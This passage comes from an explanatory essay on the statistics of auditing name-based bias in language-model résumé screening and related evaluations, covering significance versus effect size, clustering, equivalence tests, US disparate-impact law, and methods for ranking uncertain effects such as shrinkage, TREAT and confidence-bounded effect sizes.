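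Wilson and Caliskan audited embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They made 80 copies of each of 554 real résumés, with a different name on each copy. For each job description, they selected the 10% of copies most similar to it, then tested whether Black and White names were equally common among those selected.

The study made more than three million comparisons per model, so a small imbalance could be significant. For accountants, it combined 133 résumés, 80 names and 99 job descriptions, and the top 10% comes to about 105,000 selected copies. If the test treats each copy as an independent observation, a split of 50.3% to 49.7% is significant. Human resources has the fewest selected copies, about 4,750, so the split there would have to be 51.4% to 48.6%. The real imbalances may have been much larger, but they appear only in charts.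 The abstract and text give the share of tests with each result, and two of those shares, 8.6% favouring Black names and 6.3% favouring neither, don't match any whole number of tests out of 27.

A University of Washington press release (2024) reworded the result, stating that the models favoured White-associated names "85% of the time" shortly before mentioning three million comparisons. The 85% is a share of tests, but a reader could easily conclude that a White applicant would beat an equally qualified Black applicant in 85 of 100 contests. A test would count as favouring White names even if the selected copies split 51.4% to 48.6%, a gap of less than three percentage points.

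In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), an article for the Brookings Institution, Wilson and Caliskan explain that there were 27 tests, but they also write that Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time" compared with White men's. In fact, the models selected many résumés with Black men's names, though significantly fewer than with White men's in every test.

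The article also describes tests without a significant difference as cases where the names "were selected at equal rates". This is the opposite mistake, because a test can miss a real difference, especially in a small sample. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* comes close to it by taking a p-value of 0.21 to suggest that gender neither strengthens nor weakens the effect of race. With 120 scores per group, the audit could easily have missed a moderate influence.

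The share of tests that are significant does provide some useful information, because it shows how consistent the direction is. All 27 tests, across nine occupations and three models, favoured White men's names over Black men's, so the preference isn't limited to one job. The chance of 27 independent coin tosses all agreeing is about one in 67 million, but these tests are weaker evidence than that because they use the same names and all three models descend from Mistral 7B. An auditor could convey the consistency more clearly by reporting how many tests leaned each way, along with the average gap and its range.

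The choice of names mattered more than the number of comparisons. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. Wilson and Caliskan then replaced the White names with others that were about as common as the Black names. With these names, 14 of the 27 tests favoured Black names and 6 favoured White names. The original result may therefore be partly an effect of how familiar a name is, which millions more comparisons with the original names would not have revealed.

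### From tests to candidates

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called "invariance violations", the share of tests that were significant after a correction for the false discovery rate. The researchers had six language models summarise résumés, changed the name on each résumé to one from another group, and had the models summarise it again. They scored every summary for reading ease, reading time, positive or negative tone, subjectivity, and regard, which is how favourably the text presents the person. They then used paired t-tests to compare the average scores before and after the name change.

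The share was close to zero for gender in every model. For race, it was highest in Mixtral 8x7B, averaging 16.76%. The main dataset had 525 résumés, so before the correction, an average change of 0.09 standard deviations would be enough for a violation.

The paper's introduction presents this share as "meaningful differences" in summaries up to 20% of the time. The discussion makes the stronger claim that in the worst case about 20% of the remaining candidates would be "depicted in less preferable ways". That doesn't follow, because each test concerns an average over all the résumés. If changing the name made every summary one word longer, every test of reading time might be significant even if no candidate looked worse. A model could also badly misdescribe a few candidates without shifting the average enough to produce a significant result.

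Seshadri and colleagues checked their five scores against human judgement. Six recruitment professionals compared 200 pairs of summaries that differed on purpose, for example in whether they included numbers, and most of them had some preference. All five scores differed significantly between these summaries. This shows that the scores respond to changes recruiters notice, but not that recruiters would notice every statistically significant change.

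The same study shows most clearly how sample size affects the share of significant tests. Seshadri and colleagues applied Wilson and Caliskan's test to four embedding models, first to each job posting separately and then to the seven postings for each occupation combined. The average share rose from 3.66% to 30.68%. They attribute the rise mainly to the measure's sensitivity and note that combining postings increases the sample size.

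Random imbalances would have largely cancelled out when the postings were combined, and the share would have stayed low, so the rise suggests that the models leaned the same way on different postings for the same occupation. It doesn't show how large the imbalance was.

The other measure for these models, exclusion, is a raw effect, the share of the top résumés for a job that drop out of the top when the name changes. It averaged 45.75% for the top five résumés, and it does not grow with the number of job postings. But swapping a name for another from the same demographic group had a similar effect, and with one model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five. Much of the exclusion therefore reflects general instability rather than bias.

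Comparing name changes in both directions helps to separate the effect of gender from the effect of changing the name at all. For the same model, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed 63% of résumés out of the top five, while the reverse change pushed out 28%. The difference of 35 percentage points is better evidence about gender than either figure alone.

Which model looks fairest also depends on the measure. Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 had the lowest exclusion but the highest share of significant tests. This could happen if its rankings seldom change with the name, but the changes that do occur usually favour the same groups.

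### What counts as one observation?

An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about Black and White names in general is sampling names as well as answers. Suppose an audit tests 20 Black names and 20 White names, each 5,000 times, and the success rate is 30.5% for the White names and 29.5% for the Black names. Counting all 200,000 answers as independent gives a z of 4.9.

But names also differ in the age, class and region they suggest. If the true success rates of names within each group have a standard deviation of two percentage points, choosing 20 other names per group would typically shift the gap by about 0.63 points. Allowing for this reduces z to 1.5. Clustering by name limits the effective sample size, so even an unlimited number of further queries about the same 40 names could not raise z above 1.6.

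A simple remedy is to average all the answers about each name, then run the test on the 40 averages. The same method works for audits that ask about politicians, companies or countries. An auditor with two billion answers about 1,000 companies would then have a sample of 1,000.

Averaging stops repeated queries from inflating the significance score, but a tiny difference would still be significant with enough companies. Averaging also changes d. In the example with 40 names, the gap is one percentage point with or without averaging. Single yes-or-no answers have a standard deviation of about 46 points, which gives a d of 0.02. The averages have a standard deviation of only about two points, which gives a d of nearly 0.5. A reader who saw only the second figure might think that the model treats the groups very differently, although an individual applicant's chances hardly differ between them.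 The auditor should report the raw gap and say which standard deviation any d uses.

Averaging over names doesn't account for the choice of prompt either. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men, while An and colleagues found that it favoured women, and both results were highly significant. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, An and colleagues asked for a score out of 100, and the two audits may have used different versions of the model. An and colleagues got similar results with more detailed job descriptions, but those prompts still asked for a score. A narrow interval from either audit suggests that repeating it with the same type of question would give a similar result, but it doesn't measure how much the result depends on the type of question.

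When a claim is about a kind of model, each model tested counts as one observation. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. They tested thirteen models from 2024 or later, and none significantly favoured White names, which gives fairly broad support to the half of the claim about newer models. But they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5. Its 24,024 pairs measure its bias very precisely but provide no information about other models from that year.

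### NIST's advice on statistical models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses a similar problem in tests of accuracy. It distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as some pairs did among the 22 models tested.

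An auditor also has to choose whether to estimate the gap for 40 particular names or for all names like them, and should say which. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

Keller and colleagues demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that gives each question its own difficulty and treats those difficulties as draws from a common distribution. An auditor could treat names and job postings the same way. In NIST's tests, the model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it relies on more assumptions, which the evaluator needs to check.

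A mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The models in NIST's tests averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. Their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the table problems than on the fallacy problems, but their accuracy varied more from question to question.

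This breakdown can help an auditor decide whether to add names or queries. In the example with 40 names, the standard error of the gap is 0.66 percentage points, and differences between names account for about 90% of its square. Doubling the number of queries per name would reduce the standard error only to 0.65, while doubling the number of names, with 5,000 queries each, would reduce it to 0.47.

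## How large must a behavioural difference be to matter?

An auditor who has found a statistically significant gap still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter. That takes a suitable measure of the gap's size and a justified threshold.

### The same rates, measured five ways

When a model approves applications from two groups at different rates, the gap is the difference between the rates, and the risk ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher. The odds of approval are the number of approvals per refusal, so an approval rate of 80% gives odds of 4. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. Cohen's d is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the yes-or-no answers.

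| Approval rates | Gap in points | Ratio of approval rates | Ratio of refusal rates | Odds ratio | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 10 | 0.89 | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 50% and 40% | 10 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 1% and 0.7% | 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.003 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 99.7% and 98.7% | 1 | 0.99 | 4.3 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Which row is worst depends on the measure. The 90% and 80% pair is worst by d, the 1% and 0.7% pair by the ratio of approvals, and the last row by the ratio of refusals or the odds ratio.

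The gap between two approval rates shows how many people are affected. With rates of 90% and 80%, 100 fewer people are approved per 1,000 applicants in the less successful group than would be at the higher rate. With rates of 1% and 0.7%, the difference is three people. The ratio of the rates describes relative chances, and the second pair's ratio of 0.70 is a serious disadvantage for people competing for a few places. The odds ratio is easy to misread, because 0.44 in the top row doesn't mean that one group is less than half as likely to succeed. An auditor who reports both rates lets readers calculate any of these measures.

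### Cohen's d for a model that hardly varies

A further problem with ratings is that the same difference between groups can produce very different values of d. If a model rates one group 0.1 points higher than another on average, d is 2 when the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.1 when the standard deviation is 1. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random member of the favoured group outscores a random member of the other 92% of the time in the first case and 53% in the second.

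An auditor can get either figure from the same model, depending on the design of the audit. If the auditor asks about one résumé repeatedly, the standard deviation reflects only the model's randomness, which is close to zero at temperature 0, so d can be very large. With résumés of mixed quality, the standard deviation also includes the differences between candidates, so d is smaller.

The most useful standard deviation is that of the ratings among people who actually compete with each other. A bonus of 0.1 seldom changes who wins when candidates' ratings typically differ by a point, but it would decide nearly every contest on a shortlist of candidates the model rates within 0.05 of each other.

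### The four-fifths rule and the courts

American employment law uses both an effect size and a significance score. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact and expect the employer to show that the procedure is related to the job. Selection rates of 90% and 80% pass this rule, while rates of 1% and 0.7% fail it, although the first gap is 33 times as large in percentage points.

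Courts have relied more on significance. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 case about the selection of grand jurors, the Supreme Court remarked that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. The same year, it applied this threshold to the hiring of teachers in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. These standard deviations are standard errors, so the courts' measure is a z-score.

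The two tests conflict when samples are very small or very large. An employer who has ten applicants from each group and hires five from one and three from the other has a ratio of 0.60 but a z of only 0.9. An employer with 100,000 applicants per group and hiring rates of 50% and 49% has a ratio of 0.98 and a z of 4.5. The small employer may have been unlucky, since samples of ten per group break the four-fifths rule about 56% of the time even if every applicant has a 50% chance of being hired. Under the Guidelines, agencies may disregard a large difference based on small numbers, and may act on a smaller one that is both statistically and practically significant.

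Large audits of language models usually resemble the second employer. In the résumé audit by An and colleagues, acceptance rates were about 35%, so the shortfall of 1.4 percentage points for Black men gives a ratio of about 0.96. That is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, although the p-value for the shortfall was below 0.001.

Appeals courts have resolved the conflict in different ways. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), Black officers passed a written promotion test at about 87% of the white rate, a difference of 2.68 standard deviations. The court found this difference too small, noting that it would have been insignificant if two more Black officers had passed. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of Black police officers and 0.3% of white ones tested positive for cocaine, as in the last row of the table. The ratio of pass rates was 0.99, but the court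 in this case accepted significance alone as enough to show a disparate impact. The four-fifths rule misses such cases because it compares pass rates. Black officers were about four times as likely to fail the drug test, and failing could end their careers.

The rule's future is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to likely intent. The Office argued that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, much as Berkson had argued that no real data fit a normal curve exactly. The opinion still allows statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders have disputed the opinion's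 reading of Supreme Court precedent.

The EEOC has proposed rescinding the Guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and leave other agencies' use of the Guidelines unchanged. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that rescission would not repeal the law against disparate impact. It also would not affect the courts' z-score, which comes from case law. An employer could therefore still face a lawsuit over a gap that would have passed the four-fifths rule.

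### Testing whether a difference is small

An ordinary significance test can't show that a difference is small, because it only tests whether the difference is zero. For an equivalence test, the auditor declares beforehand a margin, m, the smallest difference that would matter. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, one of the null hypothesis that the difference is m or more and the other of the null hypothesis that it is −m or less. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m.

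A difference can be significant and negligible at once, or neither. The table uses a margin of two percentage points.

| 90% interval for the gap | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within two points? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | yes | yes |
| −0.5 to 0.7 | no | yes |
| 1 to 5 | yes | no |
| −1 to 5 | no | no |

Gemma's gap of 0.67 points in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit belongs in the top row. An auditor who ran only a significance test would group it with the third row, and a precise estimate near zero with the uninformative result in the bottom row.

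### An audit with declared margins

The format of an audit may change its result. In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), fourteen models judging appeals for charitable aid favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some groups when they ranked appeals side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) tested whether this reversal extends to hiring, lending and medical triage.

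The study presented twelve applications from each field, each under forty names that signalled race and gender. Five models rated the applications from 1 to 5, accepted or refused them, and ranked them in groups of four. The study made 40,726 requests, including its follow-up experiments. Four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's) in three fields and three formats gave 36 planned contrasts. None was significant after correction for the false discovery rate.

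The main planned test compared the difference between Black and White names in hiring under rating and under ranking. The difference changed by an estimated 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore ran equivalence tests, using Lukk's published effects as margins. For ratings, the margin was 0.090 points. Applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than the same applications with White names, equivalent to one application in 21 gaining a point. The 90% interval ended at 0.084, just inside the margin. The advantage in hiring is therefore smaller than the one Lukk found for aid, but it may well be real. The ordinary 95% interval, 0.002 to 0.092, excluded zero, four of the five models scored Black names higher, and the interval for lending was 0.016 to 0.074.

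Because the margin came from a previous result, not a judgement about harm, passing the test doesn't show that a difference of 0.047 points is harmless. The yes-or-no decisions are better evidence on harm. The models accepted about 56% of job applications, and Black names lowered that rate by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.2. Even with a loss of 0.5, the ratio of acceptance rates would be 0.99.

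For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions. The original data could not exclude a difference that large, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected 12,000 more placements in hiring. In the combined data, the estimated difference was 0.008 positions, and the equivalence test limited it to 0.052 in either direction. They disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result. They could exclude a difference as large as the margin only in hiring, because the smallest differences the audit could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage.

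The test compared Black and White names, but the 0.067 came from a penalty for Asian names. Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black names, so ruling out a penalty for Black names in hiring doesn't contradict the original result.

To check that the audit could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

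They also compared the demographic effects with the effect of list position, which nobody would defend as a reason to rank a candidate higher. Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049. The interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so the effect of list position is at least comparable but not demonstrably larger. The comparison helps readers who have no sense of how much a tenth of a ranking position matters. But an employer can shuffle the list so that every applicant has the same chance of being first, whereas applicants have the same name wherever they apply.

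With a reworded prompt, Black names seemed to have a much larger effect, lowering hiring ratings by 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.42. This happened because flawed sampling had paired Black names with weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. An audit can therefore find a large effect with a narrow interval just because its comparison is unfair.

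### Mistaking "not significant" for "no difference"

Developers often compress language models, for example by storing their weights with fewer bits, and report that the smaller model performs as well as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on a benchmark task. In about 71% of them, the data showed neither that the compressed model was worse nor that the two were equivalent within two percentage points.

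Singh also audited sixteen published claims of equivalence. None declared a margin, and ten attached no number to the claim at all. Eleven gave enough detail for Singh to check the sample size, and ten of those had tested enough questions for a two-point margin by Singh's formula,

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √q / m)²,

where q is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, q is typically 0.14, so a margin of 0.02 requires 2,164 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement.

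Singh's formula somewhat underestimates how many questions are needed. Singh intends it to give an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true difference is zero, but the chance is only about 60% because the estimate can fall too far from zero in either direction. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores the 80% and raises the requirement for MMLU to about 3,000 questions, so some of the ten claims may have had too little data.

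Equal averages can also hide many individual changes. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Similarly, a hiring model could have a gap of zero and still change its decision for many applicants when only the name changes. An auditor should report the share of applicants whose decision changes alongside the gap.

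### Odds ratios with intervals

A careful critique can contain the same mistake. GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark, has fifty versions of each of 100 school problems, with different names and numbers. Its creators reported that accuracy fell consistently across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested twenty of those models, all small by current standards, using a mixed model like the one NIST demonstrated. The fall was statistically significant for eight models, but only for phi-2 after correcting for twenty tests.

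They argue that the original conclusion was premature. But they also report an odds ratio with a 95% interval for every model, and these are more informative than the count of significant results.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewrites | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.91 | 0.026 |
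| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.21 to 1.07 | 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 90% | 87.6% | 0.58 | 0.14 to 1.81 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 7B | 48% | 47.7% | 0.98 | 0.53 to 1.71 | 0.954 |

The two Llama models have almost the same odds ratio, but only one result is significant before correction. Even for Gemma 7B, the interval includes a drop of nearly half in the odds. The odds ratio was below 1 in nineteen of the twenty models. Because every model answered the same problems, this is weaker evidence than nineteen independent results, but it hardly suggests that twelve models were unaffected.

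Długosz and colleagues also found that the rewritten problems contain larger numbers. When they adjusted for this, the fall was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In Phi-3.5-mini the odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers may explain much of its fall. In Gemma 2B it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, so the adjustment explained little of the fall, even though the p-value rose above 0.05.

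A report that gives an odds ratio from a mixed model should also give the raw accuracies. Phi-2's overall accuracies imply an odds ratio of 0.44, but the table gives 0.23 because the mixed model compares the odds on the same problem. An odds ratio of 0.23 lowers phi-2's chance of solving a problem from 50% to 19%, but from 99% only to 96%. Averaging over problems of varying difficulty therefore gives a smaller change in the overall odds.

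### When small effects add up

If a model gives one harmful answer in 100,000, it gives 10,000 in a billion. An update that doubled this rate would raise it by only 0.001 percentage points, a d of about 0.003, but users would receive another 10,000 harmful answers per billion. Most audits are far too small to detect this increase. Even an auditor who checked 300,000 answers and found none harmful could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about one in 100,000.

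The classic example of a small effect that accumulates comes from a 1985 paper on baseball by the psychologist Robert Abelson. Batters' true averages vary around 0.270 with a standard deviation of about 0.025, but the outcome of a single turn at bat, hit or no hit, has a standard deviation of 0.444. Skill therefore accounts for (0.025/0.444)², or about 0.3%, of the variance in a single turn. Over a season of 550 turns, luck partly averages out, and skill accounts for about 64% of the variance in the number of hits.

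David Funder and Daniel Ozer built on this argument in 2019. They proposed that psychologists regard a correlation of 0.10 as small, 0.20 as medium and 0.30 as large. Under their proposal, a correlation of 0.05 is very small for a single event but could matter over a fairly short run. With two groups of equal size, that correlation is a d of about 0.1, half of Cohen's conventional value for a small effect.

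Small effects rate higher on these benchmarks than on Cohen's, but the cutoffs are still fixed. Cohen warned against using his values where a field had better information. Bruce Thompson wrote in 2001 that applying such cutoffs as rigidly as the 0.05 threshold would be "stupid in another metric". Knowing that a correlation is typical of personality research does not help a lender decide how many wrongful refusals to accept.

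Not every small effect accumulates. Farid Anvari and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers who claim an effect accumulates need to show how, since people may adapt to an influence or other influences may cancel it. In hiring, whether a small gap adds up depends partly on whether it is measured for one applicant or across all of a company's applicants. Suppose a model accepts about 30% of applications, but accepts those from one group half a percentage point less often. Someone in that group who sends 100 applications loses half an interview on average, while luck typically moves their total by four or five. A company that screens ten million applications from the group turns away 50,000 more of them than it would without the gap. The losses all fall on one group if every employer uses that model, but some of them cancel if employers use models that favour different groups, as those in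 the audit by Gao and colleagues did.

An auditor can base the margin on the consequences of a difference instead of a fixed benchmark. A lender that handles two million applications a year from a group, and would tolerate at most 1,000 wrongful refusals caused by names, needs a margin of 0.05 percentage points. If swapping the name changes the model's answer in 2% of pairs, and the true gap is zero, the lender needs about 685,000 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. A margin of one percentage point would need only about 1,700 pairs but would allow up to 20,000 wrongful refusals a year.

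## How should a ranked list be built from uncertain effect estimates?

Sorting by a significance score favours precisely measured components. At the courier company, sorting by the t statistic put change B first because it had been heavily tested. Sorting by estimated hours saved put D first, though it had barely been tested, because noisy estimates are more likely to be extreme. Ranking by a lower bound or by a shrunken estimate allows for noise and still gives each change a score in hours.

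### Lower bounds and shrinkage

Lower-bound ranking sorts the changes by the lower end of each one's 95% interval, which is the estimate minus 1.96 standard errors. For A, that is 0.5 − 1.96 × 0.2, or 0.108 hours. If some effects are negative, the analyst uses whichever end of the interval is closer to zero, as Evert does for words.

Shrinkage pulls every estimate towards a common value. The simplest version assumes that the true savings from all the changes a company might try follow a normal curve around zero, with a standard deviation of τ (the prior standard deviation). The best guess for each change is then

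estimate × τ² / (τ² + standard error²).

Suppose τ is 0.3 hours. A's multiplier is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.04), or 0.69, and D's is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.4), or 0.18.

| Change | Hours saved | Standard error | 95% lower bound | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.061 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.63 | below zero | 0.17 |

Sorting by lower bound, which is a saving the company can be fairly confident of getting, gives A, C, B, D. D comes last because it has no such saving. Sorting by shrunken estimate, which is the saving to expect on average, gives A, D, C, B. D comes second because its shrunken estimate is still larger than C's six minutes.

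The lower bound requires no assumption about other changes, but the order depends on the confidence level. With 50% intervals, D would come first, with a lower bound of 0.47 hours compared with 0.37 for A. With shrinkage, the order depends on τ. If τ is 0.1, the order is A, C, B, D, the same as for the 95% lower bound, and if τ is above about 0.64, D comes first. An analyst with hundreds of components can estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates, but with only four components, τ is mostly a guess.

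Both methods rank A first, so a company that has to adopt one change now should choose A. But neither list is a good guide to what to test next. If τ is 0.3, there is about a 28% chance that D saves more than A, and testing D on another 45 deliveries per group would make its estimate as precise as A's.

### The argument over gene lists

Biologists argued for years about these choices when making short lists of genes whose activity differs between, for example, diseased and healthy tissue. A microarray measures every gene on the same samples, so sample size doesn't vary between genes. The argument was about genes with unequal noise and t statistics calculated from a handful of samples.

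The volcano plot is the standard picture of the problem. Each gene is a point whose horizontal position is the logarithm of its fold change and whose height is −log₁₀ of its p-value. Genes with large and significant changes are in the top left and top right corners. Sorting by p-value takes genes from the top down, while sorting by the size of the fold change takes them from the outer edges inward.

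The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project, led by the US Food and Drug Administration, published its main results in 2006. It sent the same two RNA samples, a general human reference and one from human brain, to three laboratories for each of five types of chip. *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity* reports that when two laboratories using the same type of chip ranked genes by fold change, their lists usually shared nearly 90% of their genes, even when each list had only 20. When they ranked genes by p-value, lists of up to 100 genes shared 20% to 40%, and the overlap approached 90% only for lists of several thousand.

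The t statistics varied so much because each laboratory estimated a gene's standard deviation from only five measurements per sample. For a typical gene with a fourfold change, t would average about 23 but could easily be 9 in one experiment and 37 in the next, while the estimated fold change would stay between about 3.5 and 4.5. Thousands of genes differed between the two samples, so many of those with the highest t probably ranked there because their standard deviations were underestimated. *Linear models enable powerful differential activity analysis in massively parallel reporter assays* found a similar pattern in experiments on which stretches of DNA switch genes on. The elements ranked in the top 200 only by an ordinary t-test varied less than those ranked there only by a rival method, but they also had smaller effects.

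MAQC recommended ranking by fold change after a loose p-value cutoff, and several statisticians objected. In *A comparison of fold-change and the t-statistic for microarray data analysis*, Witten and Tibshirani (2007) invented a deliberately poor score, the difference between the cubes of a gene's two average log activities. Its lists were more reproducible than those from fold change but less accurate.

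They also argued that the choice between fold change and t is biological. In one of their examples, one gene's average activity falls from 200 to about 50 with a t of 1.7, while another's falls from 101.2 to 100.2 with a t of 12. In their simulations, fold change was more accurate when they defined the true order by the size of the change, and t was more accurate when they defined it by the change relative to the gene's noise. But the ordinary t-test never did better than a modified one that adds a constant to every gene's standard deviation, which stops genes with tiny standard deviations from rising to the top. A constant of zero gives the ordinary t, and a very large one ranks genes by fold change.

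Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007), in *Reproducibility of microarray data*, objected to judging ranking methods by how much their lists overlap. They compared the top 100 genes from two types of chip and found 14 in common when ranked by p-value and 64 when ranked by fold change. But the 86 genes that the p-value lists didn't share had all changed at least 8.5-fold. Both p-value lists were correct, and they overlapped little because there were far more than 100 strong candidates. They also warned that if a treatment has no effect, every gene that passes a loose cutoff is a false finding.

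MAQC gives strong evidence against ranking by an ordinary t-statistic from five replicates. Its evidence for ranking by fold change is narrower, because the laboratories measured the same RNA repeatedly, without the variation between patients or animals found in most studies. In simulations with noisier replicates and few real changes, *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity* itself found that ranking by fold change alone gave many false positives, and that adding a p-value cutoff removed most of them.

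### Testing against a minimum effect

A gene that passes both a p-value cutoff and a fold-change cutoff may still have a true change below the fold-change cutoff, because the p-value is evidence only that the change isn't zero, and the estimated fold change may be too high by chance. *edgeR v4* warns that combining the cutoffs tends to favour genes with low activity, whose fold changes are noisy, and can fail to control the false discovery rate.

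McCarthy and Smyth (2009), in *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*, combined the two cutoffs in one test. The analyst declares a minimum effect, m, and TREAT tests the null hypothesis that the true effect is between −m and m. This is the reverse of an equivalence test. The p-value is mainly determined by

(|estimate| − m) / standard error.

If the courier company sets m at three minutes, C has a p-value of about 0.01 and A about 0.02, so both pass at the 0.05 level. B's estimate is exactly three minutes, so it fails despite its t of 6. If m is six minutes, only A passes. Changing m also changes the order, since C has the lowest p-value at three minutes and A has the lowest at six. TREAT is good for selecting components, but sorting by its p-values ranks them by strength of evidence rather than effect size.

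McCarthy and Smyth compared six rankings by AUROC, which here is the chance that a gene with a change above the minimum ranks higher than a gene without one. They used simulated experiments with two arrays per group and 99 real arrays that compared the same two cell types. For the real data, they ranked genes using two arrays at a time and took the other 97 as the truth. The moderated t in the table pulls each gene's standard deviation towards that of a typical gene.

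| Ranking | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t | 0.953 | 0.785 |
| Moderated t | 0.992 | 0.972 |
| Moderated t with a fold-change cutoff | 0.994 | 0.976 |
| Fold change with a moderated t cutoff | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Fold change | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| TREAT | 0.997 | 0.983 |

TREAT ranked first in both the simulated and the real data, but it led plain fold change by only about 0.0003 and 0.001 respectively. Most of the improvement came from dropping the ordinary t-statistic. The stronger argument for TREAT is that its p-values test whether a change exceeds a minimum size chosen as large enough to matter. *From reads to genes to pathways* (2016), a guide to analysing RNA sequencing data, uses a version of TREAT with a 1.5-fold minimum because an ordinary test had found more than 5,000 significant genes.

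### Ranking by confident effect size

With TREAT, the analyst has to choose the minimum effect size, and a poor choice can give a list of thousands of genes or none. *Topconfects* (Harrison, Pattison and colleagues, 2019) instead runs TREAT at every minimum, controlling the false discovery rate at 5% each time. It ranks genes by their "confect", short for confident effect size, which is the largest minimum at which a gene is still significant.

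A confect is a lower bound on effect size that gets stricter towards the top of the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual way to control the false discovery rate, keeps the largest set of k genes whose p-values are all at or below 0.05 × k/N, where N is the number of genes tested. With 10,000 genes, a set of 1,000 needs p-values of 0.005 or less, and a set of 10 needs p-values of 0.00005 or less. Fewer genes remain as the minimum effect size rises, so each needs stronger evidence.

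Harrison and colleagues simulated 15,000 genes with 2 to 128 samples per group and checked how many of the true top 20, 100 and 500 each ranking found. Sorting by p-value did poorly throughout. Sorting by confect did well, and so did sorting by the lower bound of an ordinary 95% interval. The lower bound fell behind only when noise differed greatly between genes and there were few samples. Sorting by the estimate did worst when noise differed that much, but did well in a simulation designed to match real cancer data. The lower bound is therefore usually good enough for ordering components. Confects also guarantee that, among the genes ranked above any chosen value, the expected share with a true change smaller than that value is at most 5%.

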